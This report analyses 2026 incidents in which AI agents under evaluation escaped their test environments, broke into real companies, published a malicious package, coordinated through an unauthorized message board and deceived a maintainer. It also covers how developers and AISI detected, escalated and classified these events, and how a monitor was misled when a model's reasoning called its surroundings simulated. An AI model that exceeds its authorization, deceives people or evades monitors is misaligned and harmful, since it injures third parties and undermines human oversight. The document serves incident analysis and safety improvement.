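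Each stage can also miss real incidents. If each caught 90% of them, the two together would catch 81%, since an incident has to pass both. False alarms are also a problem at this scale. A reviewer that wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in a thousand would produce about 9,200 false alarms from 9.2 million transcripts. People would then have to separate these from the real incidents, and they sometimes get this wrong. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some of its automated monitors' warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives.

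The larger scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring, but it is weak evidence that the scan would catch incidents nobody knew about. A scan that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the people who designed this scan already knew what those four looked like.

Anthropic also tested whether one of its monitors, a model that checks transcripts after the fact for reckless or destructive behavior, would have caught the three incidents the company reported in July. The monitor would probably have missed the one involving the model Claude Mythos 5, where it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to treat the activity as allowed. When the testers removed the reasoning and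 left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

Although the reasoning can mislead a monitor, removing it would not work everywhere, because the monitor may then have too little information to detect harm. In another of the incidents, the monitor raised an alarm only because the model had identified the harm in its reasoning.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes further unintended actions, some on government websites. A State Department official told Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, that an Anthropic model under test had submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August. The company discovered the cases in late September, about four to five months after the first application. It considers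 them much less severe than the break-ins, so they do not contradict the result of the larger scan, but they show that this result did not rule out other incidents.

### Three days at the AI Security Institute

AISI noticed a similar problem much sooner. Its *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity evaluation of seven models, with 122 runs in total. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 actions outside the limits of the test, some of them aimed at real people and organizations. AISI has found no resulting harm.

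On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found that it had proposed a malicious change to a public software project. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It then reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading.

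| Event | When it happened | When the organization noticed | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | April | 24 July | Agentic search, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | Scan of transcripts that staff came across while preparing an outside review |
| AISI's incident | 25–28 July | 28 July | General network monitoring |

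AISI ran its tests on its own systems, with a security team watching the traffic, while Anthropic's incidents took place in environments that another company had built. AISI's alarm responded to network traffic, so it did not depend on the agent's account of what it was doing. The evaluation was still running when the alarm went off, so staff could stop it. Anthropic's seven runs each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a live monitor would have had time to step in.

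AISI was also lucky that an agent used Tor, because only that raised the alarm. Agents had been acting out of bounds since 25 July, but AISI had deliberately given them internet access, so ordinary web traffic would not have looked suspicious. AISI acknowledges that it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. An alarm would have been easier to design in Anthropic's case, since any outside connection would have been a sign that something was wrong.

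An outsider also noticed the agent before AISI stopped it. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced a timeline from AISI's technical report that runs to 34.5 hours for the most serious case. During that time a member of the public warned on the project's page that the proposed code contained malware, and the agent denied it. The agent was posting under invented identities, so readers of the warning had little chance of tracing the agent to a government test.

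The delay of about three days is also a minimum, since AISI is checking its past evaluations for similar behavior it could have missed.

### How many runs someone would have to read

Six runs out of 141,006 is one in 23,501. If reviewers read a randomly chosen share *f* of the runs, the chance that they miss all six is about (1 − *f*)⁶. With a 1% sample, they would have about a 6% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.99⁶). To have a 95% chance, they would need to read about 39% of the runs.

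Drawing one bad run would reveal only one of the three incidents. Four of the six bad runs belonged to the same incident, and the other two incidents consisted of one run each. To find all three, reviewers would have to draw both of those single runs and at least one of the four.

| Share of runs read | Number of runs | Chance of catching at least one of the six | Chance of catching all three incidents |
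|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 6% | Less than 0.001% |
| 10% | 14,101 | 47% | 0.3% |
| 39% | About 55,000 | 95% | 13% |
| 97.5% | About 137,500 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

These figures assume that a reviewer who opens a bad transcript always recognizes it. If reviewers recognized only half of them, the 1% sample would have about a 3% chance of success. Reviewing a small sample, as Anthropic generally did before July, can show how a model usually behaves but is a poor way to find events this rare.

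### What a clean sample can rule out

If reviewers read *n* randomly chosen runs and find no incidents, the problem could still exist, but its true rate is probably below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a clean sample would be surprising at any higher rate.

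If Anthropic had checked a 1% sample of its 141,006 runs and found no misbehavior, it could have concluded only that the rate was below 3 in 1,410, or one in 470. There could still have been up to 300 bad runs in the full set, fifty times as many as the July search found. A tester would need about 70,500 runs without misbehavior to show that a model misbehaves less often than once in 23,501 runs.

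The rule cannot be applied to the larger scan to show that further break-ins are rarer than 3 in 481 million. It requires a random sample of the runs in question and a search that detects every incident. Many of the 481 million transcripts came from settings quite unlike the tests in which the break-ins happened, so including them makes the rate look lower but provides little information about those tests.

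Reviewers are much more likely to find bad runs if those runs are clustered, as the known ones were. All seven of Anthropic's came from tests that Irregular had built, and four came from a single test. Axios reports that Irregular also found a very similar break-in by OpenAI's models. At AISI, all 10 bad runs came from one evaluation. Nine were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5 and one was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while the other five models had none in 44 runs. Someone who read 30 of AISI's 122 runs at random would have had about a 95% chance of opening at least one of the 10.

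Reviewers who sample by task read a few runs of every test, so a test that ran only ten times isn't missed because others ran thousands of times. Suppose a developer ran one test ten times and four of the runs went wrong. Reading two of the ten gives a 67% chance of catching at least one bad run, while a random 1% sample of all the developer's runs would have about a 4% chance of including any of the four. Once reviewers find a bad run, they can read every other run of that test and then look at other tests from the same builder.

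This helps much less when a failure is rare within its own test. If a test ran 100 times and went wrong once, reading two runs would catch the failure only 2% of the time. Developers need automatic monitors that check every run for failures like these. Since July, Anthropic has added monitors that block a model and alert a person when the model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It found that they reliably caught the behavior in the known incidents, though it built them after learning of the first three.

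## How warnings were passed on at OpenAI before July 2026

Unlike at Anthropic, where nobody knew about the break-ins until staff searched old records, staff at OpenAI saw warning signs while the agents were still running, and some investigated. OpenAI kept testing, and in July 2026 its agents worked together without permission, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

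Most of what the public knows about the earlier warnings comes from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. Two staff members of METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, investigated the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings, which mostly concern 7 to 13 July and do not cover OpenAI's own investigation. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, so the account of who knew what is OpenAI's own. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company, so that account may change.

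### From the first trace to the stop

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew, by OpenAI's account | Days before the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Agents leave the earliest known trace in the logs | Nobody, as far as is known | 90 |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | That team | 54 |
| 27 June | Responders investigate an alert, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop | On-call staff | 22 |
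| 5 July | Responders find a serious compromise of an internal service and begin repairs | Responders and their leaders | 14 |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume | Not stated | 12 |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI | 8–6 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | The public | 3 |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the evaluation | Security responders | 0 |
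| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible | The public | – |

The break-in at Hugging Face began 46 days after the May observation and 14 days after the June alert. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation eight days later.

The right start date depends on the hazard. On 20 April an agent only wrote a file to an internal service, which may have been harmless. On 12 May an agent left the first message for others, and by 26 May agents had reached the internet without permission. For agents getting out of their test environment, 26 May is the better start date, and the internal team noticed this at about the same time.

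Counted from 20 April to OpenAI's disclosure, the recognition lag is 92 days:

36 (until a team noticed) + 32 (until on-call staff knew) + 22 (until the stop) + 2 (until disclosure) = 92

The 32-day figure makes escalation look better than it was, because OpenAI gives no sign that the May observation ever reached the on-call staff, who learned of the agents' messages from a new alert. If the leaders of incident response were the only people with the authority to stop the evaluation, escalation took up to 54 days and classification took almost no time.

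Most of OpenAI's delay came after someone had noticed the problem, whereas almost all of Anthropic's was in detection. A better search of old transcripts would therefore have done little to shorten OpenAI's delay.

### The May observation

In its report, OpenAI discloses little about what happened in May. It does not name the team that saw the agents' messages and internet access, or say whom the team told or what the team decided.

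Halting the work at that point would have delayed several new research models that OpenAI was training, and the evidence for doing so was weak. Nobody knew of any damage. An engineer could also have put the messages down to badly built tasks. Some training tasks depended on files that the agents had no permitted way to get, and the first message was a request for one of those files.

Telling the security staff, on the other hand, would have taken almost no effort. OpenAI had not allowed these agents to use the internet, so when they did, a barrier that other teams relied on had failed. Those teams needed to know, even if the agents had done nothing harmful online.

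Anyone who followed up the team's observation might also have learned that agents were already acting on outside systems with other people's credentials. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated run had used Hugging Face users' leaked credentials to write to the company's site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July breach.

The delay may have made the models more dangerous. The model that led the July attack was in training while agents could use the message board and the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published alongside the technical report, describes a rise in severe forms of unauthorized communication during a training run that contributed to this model. OpenAI believes the training reinforced this behavior.

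### The June alert

On 27 June, a security monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. They found that agents were using an internal service as a message board and a way to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

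This advice has some merit, because ExploitGym asks agents to hack and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the most the agents could do. When a security engineer traces suspicious traffic to a hacking test, the explanation is often harmless. OpenAI does not report that the on-call staff knew about the internet access seen in May.

OpenAI's own network was not part of the task. The company also meant the agents to work separately, so once they shared discoveries in their messages, the test could no longer show what each could do alone. OpenAI would have lost some results by stopping the run, but those results were no longer reliable. Stopping was therefore the better choice on the evidence available on 27 June, and making that choice did not require anyone to foresee an attack on another company.

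The responders also seem to have missed the most serious fact, which was that agents had gained administrator access to the internal service the day before. The agents kept using it until 4 July. According to OpenAI, responders found signs of this access only after the service had failed. A fuller investigation in June might have changed the advice.

### The repair and the restart

The agents used the service so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorized account and other signs of an administrator-level compromise. This time the company quickly took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness and reported it to the software's maker. A rebuilt version was running early on 6 July, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

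OpenAI writes that the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Even so, restarting the tests is the hardest of these decisions to defend. In June, staff could still believe that the agents were only probing. By 5 July they had evidence of a successful takeover, and the decision to revoke the agents' credentials suggests they knew its source.

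Fixing the weakness and changing the credentials makes sense against a human intruder, who then has to start again from outside. But OpenAI was about to put new agents inside the same environment, with the same kind of task and the same reasons to look for a way out. Nobody had shown that the new agents could not find another weakness, and they found one within about a day.

The rebuild also wiped the message board. Staff had preserved the old service's storage, but the new version would have looked clean to anyone who checked it. The fix briefly appeared to have worked, much as an undamaged shuttle flight had reassured NASA's engineers after a repair.

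### The stop on 19 July

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by an autonomous system of AI agents. Hugging Face did not know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. Someone who knew about all the events since May might also have asked what OpenAI's agents had been doing on the weekend of the intrusion.

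An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems ended the evaluation on 19 July. Agents had been attacking those systems separately, and the alert did not result from their attack on Hugging Face. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the agents' main message board between 8 and 13 July, and estimates that about 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's account of those days mentions no alert. The company had software that monitors models' reasoning for misconduct, but was not running it on these evaluations.

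The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Nine days later, AISI's staff ended every run within an hour of their own alert.

On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, whose own investigation had found traces of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day, writing in its first statement that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally" (OpenAI, 2026). This is true of the alert on 19 July, but Hugging Face had already detected the break-in and announced it.

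The statement left out the warnings of May and June, which OpenAI described in its technical report 36 days later. OpenAI presented the statement's findings as preliminary, so its leaders may not yet have known about those warnings. But it did treat the risk as present, writing that the incident implied that "these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings".

### Structural secrecy or bad judgment

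Much of this fits Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy. One team knew in May that agents could get online. The on-call staff knew in June that agents were exchanging messages and moving through the network, and the leaders of incident response knew in July about the compromised service. Together, these facts describe agents that cooperate, leave their test environment and take control of other systems. OpenAI gives no sign that anyone knew all of them before 19 July.

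The idea explains the June decision less well. The on-call staff had traced the alert to the agents and knew about the message board. They did not know everything, but they knew enough to stop the run or ask someone more senior. Their advice looks more like a misjudgment than a breakdown in communication. Axios wrote that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs", which are two different problems. Sending reports to more people would help with missed signs, but not if those people also see the reported behavior as normal for a hacking test.

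OpenAI's sentence about its leaders conflates the same two problems. The leaders could not have known about the message board unless someone told them, and even then they might have misjudged its significance.

The explanation is also convenient for the leaders, because it places the failure at levels below them. No public evidence contradicts it, but outsiders have no records like the dated memos that the Challenger commission could compare with managers' testimony. OpenAI's summary quotes the agents' reasoning at length, though neither of its documents quotes anything staff wrote to one another in May or June.

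### What people could have known at the time

OpenAI picked the May and June warnings out of its records after the breach, and its report does not include the number of similar alerts that staff had closed without harm. If on-call staff handled hundreds of alerts about hacking tests that spring, misjudging one would look less careless.

Some specialists were surprised too. One of the outside investigators published an essay titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that models' capabilities had grown faster than the company expected, but that there were also things to improve internally (*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026).

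Other evidence predates the breach, so hindsight cannot have shaped it. In May 2026, METR published a report on AI agents inside leading companies, with contributions from OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated 28 May, lists loss of control among the company's risk categories and has a section on detecting and triaging safety incidents. Unlike the organizations in Turner's cases, OpenAI had a name and a procedure for the problem within days of the internal team's observation.

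On 20 July, the day before it disclosed its part in the breach, OpenAI said it had paused another model, not yet released, for similar behavior. The model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company as saying that the misconduct occurred during "limited, monitored internal use". OpenAI then replayed some of the earlier situations with new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the misconduct.

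When staff at OpenAI were watching how the model behaved, they treated an escape as a reason to stop without knowing what would happen to Hugging Face. But in June, security responders learned of the agents' behavior through a network alert, and they seem to have judged it as a network alert.

Reporting a failed barrier required no prediction, though it would be unfair to blame the May team for not foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote in its technical report of 26 August that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its summary of the same date, it wrote that they "should have", and conceded that weaknesses in how it escalated and responded to early warnings contributed to the incident.

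### The new rules for escalation

OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan under which automated monitoring, employees or users could flag a possible incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. In August, OpenAI promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart.

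The technical report describes two planned changes. OpenAI would define severity levels, with a list of behaviors that staff must escalate and a response for each level. Examples of these behaviors include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorized coordination between agents, and getting past another organization's security. OpenAI would also specify who can make decisions such as pausing work, isolating systems and approving a restart.

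Both the May observation and the June alert would have met these triggers, but that is weak evidence that the triggers work, since OpenAI wrote them with those events in mind. The restart rule might have made more difference, because it would have required a named person to decide on 7 July that it was safe to continue.

Some measures were in force by 26 August. Software that monitors models' reasoning now pages researchers and security engineers when it detects dangerous behavior. For the most severe alerts, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, whereas NASA's managers had expected engineers to prove that a launch was unsafe. Those who wanted to continue could not have met that burden on 27 June, because the responders had confirmed that the agents were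 behaving as the alert suggested.

The rule could also have limited the damage on 19 July. OpenAI aims to send the page within 30 minutes, so with another 30 minutes for the check, staff would have paused the runs by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the stored secrets. But the July alert came from a different tool, so the rule would have helped only if it also covered that tool.

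OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The company improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they may work less well on a new kind of misconduct. A day is also much less notice than staff had in May and June. The monitoring is most useful if the page reaches someone who will stop the run.

On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a procedure for publishing cases of misalignment. Fried and Sabin report that any employee may flag a case for review. OpenAI aims to publish the simplest cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but complex cases may take longer. If reviewers decide against disclosing an incident, employees who disagree can appeal to senior leaders. This would have given the May team a way to reach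 those leaders. But the procedure governs what OpenAI tells the public, and flagging a case for publication does not stop a run.

Later announcements mostly concern tools. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offered early guidelines for investigating misalignment, while the company was still working on a framework to codify its practices. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), from October, describes layers of automated monitoring followed by a human response. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, has a section on incident response. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that OpenAI's systems now halt training automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the instruction.

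It is less clear whether the severity levels and decision rights are in force. They matter less when a model reaches the internet, because an automatic halt requires no decision. If the software does not recognize misconduct, OpenAI will still depend on an employee to notice it and tell someone with the authority to stop the run.

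## How the description of an event decides which risk it counts as

When OpenAI's on-call staff found agents moving through the company's network in June 2026, they seem to have treated this as normal for a hacking test. Companies make a similar judgment in public when they describe an incident. A company that calls a break-in a configuration error can correct the configuration without changing the debate over whether AI models will act against their developers' intentions. Calling the same break-in misalignment means that this long-debated risk has become a present one.

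Anthropic, Google and Meta all had to describe break-ins that happened in tests run with Irregular. Anthropic changed its description within six weeks.

### Anthropic's July description

Anthropic's incidents took place in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden information. The prompts incorrectly stated that Claude had no internet access. On 30 July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test. The company conceded that there was no sharp line between the two kinds of failure.

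Anthropic had several reasons for this view. Claude had kept looking for the flag, as instructed, and showed no sign of having its own goal. In its reasoning, it mostly treated the systems it encountered as part of the exercise, which Anthropic considered arguably reasonable given the prompt. Claude had used an open connection, whereas OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to get out. The newest of the three models had also stopped its attack once it recognized that the target was real.

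But the same post contained evidence against this description. Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking after it recognized that its target was real. Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and wrote that doing so on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. It needed a phone number to open an account, and it tried to get money to pay for one. Anthropic wrote that this fell short of ideal behavior. The news site Forkast used the reported behavior to challenge Anthropic's classification.

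On 31 August, Anthropic described the incidents as a failure of operational security and two alignment issues, and said the design of the tests had contributed. On 9 September, it published a full assessment in which it called the models' actions misaligned. It had found biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified what they were doing, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

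### The experiments behind the change

Anthropic needed to know whether the models had attacked real systems because they thought the systems were fake. A model's written reasoning cannot settle this, since it may leave out things that affect the model's choices, so the researchers used resampling. They cut off the record of a run at a chosen point, edited what the model had just seen, and had the model continue from there many times. If the models attacked because they thought the targets were fake, evidence that the targets were real should have made attacks less common.

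The researchers returned to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its PyPI plan and added signs that it was on the real internet. The share of continuations in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of continuations.

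Mythos 5 could recognize evidence that a system was real. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model each result from the run on its own, the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly reached that judgment in its reasoning in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It also tended to continue what it was already doing. A reminder that only the named systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time when that was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

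Opus 4.7 responded to different evidence. When Anthropic questioned it at points during the attack, it said in 89% of answers that the company was real and in 75% that the model had authorization. A registration record showing that the business was years old barely changed how often it went on interacting with the target, from 69% of continuations to 67%. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23%, and an explicit note from the operator cut it to zero. So the model usually respected a prohibition it saw, but it hardly ever checked for one. Its reasoning questioned ownership or authorization in only 1.5% of reruns.

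The results for the third model, an internal research model, undermined one of the main reasons for Anthropic's optimism in July. In the original run, the model had stopped after recognizing a real company. When the researchers replayed the run from that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome may have been lucky. Anthropic notes that the model might still have stopped later.

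In July the company had also cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. But in a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 22% for the older Opus 4.7. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

These experiments have weaknesses. A continuation starts from a record in which the model may already be misbehaving, which could make further misbehavior more likely. Other AI models graded most of the outputs, and Anthropic's staff could not check all of them. The wording of a question also affected the models' answers. The comparison between continuations with and without evidence of a real target is more reliable, because both start from the same record and are graded the same way.

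That comparison shows that Mythos 5's doubts about the simulation did little to restrain it, but not that the model secretly knew the truth. Anthropic found hints of unspoken doubts in the model's internal activity, though it considers them inconclusive on their own. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

### A known failure in a new place

In September, Anthropic described the incidents as serious and worse than anything it had previously reported about its models, but not as a new kind of misalignment. Claude Fable 5 had already found excuses for price-fixing in a business test, and Claude Mythos Preview had recklessly searched for users' credentials. In each of the 2026 incidents, a single model was working on its assigned task. Anthropic found no coordination with other agents and no attempt to hide what the model had done.

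The evidence supports this, but whether a failure is of a new kind doesn't settle whether the risk is present. The price-fixing happened in an evaluation, while Mythos 5's package ran on 15 real systems and gave the model credentials that it used to enter a security company's database. A failure known from tests had reached people who had nothing to do with the test. The phrase "no new kind of misalignment" could reassure readers much as "in-family" reassured NASA about foam. Anthropic itself, however, called the incidents warning shots and added tests for the behavior to its pre-release checks.

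The new description also led the company to examine how it had trained the model. Its July remedies had mostly concerned network controls, monitoring and clearer prompts. In September it reported that it had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had practiced on impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. Anthropic chose the other version, partly because employees found it much more usable, and now considers leaving out these exercises a mistake.

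Anthropic published its July account six days after finding the incidents and said that details might change, so its haste is easy to defend. But it could have published just as quickly without taking a position on the cause. It did report enough of the models' behavior for outsiders to dispute its conclusion, and it has also released the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

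### Google and Meta

Google learned of its incidents at about the same time as Anthropic but took much longer to disclose them. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing* that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May, during an exercise whose fictional target had the same name as a real company. In one case the model guessed passwords until it got in, and in the other two it used credentials it had found in a public repository. Irregular told Sabin that it had notified all the relevant AI companies in late July. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them.

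Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which relays reports from The Verge and the *Journal*, says Google did not disclose the intrusions earlier because it did not consider them an example of misalignment. Google called the episode "mistaken identity", and Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said the model had "acted appropriately" because it stopped when it realized its mistake. Google's classification of the event determined whether it told the public. Google did contact the affected companies, but about seven weeks passed between Irregular's notice and Google's confirmation.

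The case closely resembles that of Opus 4.7, which also attacked a real company that shared a name with a fictional one. If Google's account is accurate, Gemini behaved better, because it stopped all three times and Opus 4.7 never stopped on its own judgment. In *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, Kerns (2026) blames human error and adds that Gemini reportedly retrieved no information.

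But Gemini guessed passwords and used other people's credentials before it stopped. A model that attacks the wrong target by mistake may still be misaligned. Anthropic judged Opus 4.7 reckless because it had not checked whether it was attacking the right target. Anthropic's replays also showed that a model that stops once may not stop the next time. Neither Sabin nor Bot Mutiny mentions a similar test of Gemini.

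Meta blamed its testing partner, saying that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had given its model Muse Spark internet access (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Muse Spark then exploited a security vulnerability in another company. The misconfiguration explains how the model got online, but not why it attacked a company once it was there. A spokesperson promised a "full retrospective" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*).

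Two days after Meta's disclosure, US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that such misconfigurations were "unacceptable when the stakes are this high". She asked whether Meta had rerun the model from earlier states, questioned it about its behavior or tried controlled variations of the test. Anthropic's researchers used all three methods, and the results led Anthropic to change its view.

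| Event | First description | Later description | Disclosure date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three incidents, the earliest in April | Closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure | 31 August: operational failure and two alignment issues; 9 September: misalignment, in the form of biased reasoning and recklessness | 30 July |
| Anthropic: fourth incident, in January | Less concerning than the others, because the model repeatedly tried to give up | METR due to investigate | 9 September |
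| AISI: unauthorized actions in July | Serious security incident, including unprompted deception of a real person | Anthropic planned its own assessment of its model's behavior | 4 August |
| Meta: one incident, date not given | Misconfiguration by a testing partner | Full retrospective promised | 5 August |
| Google: three break-ins in May | Mistaken identity, not misalignment | Reported unchanged on 12 October | 18 September |

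The first description of an event can also stay in use after the evidence no longer supports it. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, is dated 1 September, the day after Anthropic acknowledged two alignment issues, but its AI-generated summary mentions only misconfigured test environments as the cause. The monitor's entry on Meta, *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), describes the model as misconfigured, although Meta's statement was about the test.

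### Permissive tests or predicted behavior

Some commentators see the 2026 events mainly as failures by people. An article in The National Interest (2026) points out that in OpenAI's case, people had lowered the model's safety limits, designed the test environment, and given the agents a tool that could reach the internet. Other people could have reviewed and prevented each decision. The article also suggests that companies try to draw attention away from their own choices by talking about where the technology is heading. Others suspected a publicity stunt, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

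Anthropic's findings partly support this view. In its prompts, Anthropic told the models to attack something, gave them false information about the internet and set no limits on where to look. Some of the tasks had become impossible. The research model's target shut down after 24 hours, and an early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to give up, but the command for doing so did not work. When researchers gave the research model a permitted way to abandon its broken task, the model used it every time, within four turns of finding the target gone. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened on a properly isolated network, and that such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use.

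This may be the more useful way for a security team to look at the events, since isolating the network works regardless of why the model acted. In SecureWorld's *Second Lab, Same Failure*, Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, advises, "Don't rely on intent, rely on controls."

But people who warned about misalignment were worried about exactly this situation, in which a control fails or an instruction leaves a gap and the model does harm to finish its task. The open connection let Mythos 5 publish malware but did not require it to. Anthropic replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, using both Mythos 5 and other models. Mythos 5 declined to proceed on the next turn in about 23% of replays, while Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 declined every time. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 were continuing another model's record for a single turn, so the figures do not predict how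 they would behave over a whole run. Still, if the test conditions fully explained the attack, the models should have behaved much more alike.

AISI's case is harder to blame on a configuration error, because its agents were meant to have internet access. The agent with the invented identities used them to pressure a maintainer to approve its code. Out-Law reports that AISI listed five possible contributing factors, including disabled safeguards and the lack of explicit rules about what the agents could do online. The institute still said it had never seen such severe deception of a real person "unprompted, in the real world".

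The test conditions and the models' tendencies both contributed. The two explanations imply different behavior outside hacking tests, where there is less evidence. Anthropic ran simulations of ordinary software and data work in which a model could finish only by testing or breaking the limits of its environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross those limits in 59% of runs and the older Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, but Mythos 5.1 never did. The behavior therefore also occurs outside hacking exercises, and training can probably reduce it. Nobody knows how often real users give a model an impossible task with unclear limits.

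On this evidence, the events at Anthropic and AISI are instances of the failure people had predicted. Google's and Meta's cases are less certain, because neither company has published comparable evidence about why its model acted as it did.

### Degrees of loss of control

A company could accept that its model was misaligned and still deny that anyone had lost control of it, depending on how it defines loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report uses a stricter definition, under which there must be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organization Apollo Research, note that the European definition arguably already covered events of 2025, such as a coding agent that wiped a company's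 database against explicit instructions. None of the 2026 break-ins meets the stricter definition, because every run either ended by itself or stopped when staff intervened.

To get past this disagreement, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 12 scenarios concrete enough to estimate their cost, and proposed three degrees of loss of control. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The line between the first two is about $1.4 billion in economic damage, the US government's 2011 threshold for a national-level cyberattack on data, adjusted for inflation.

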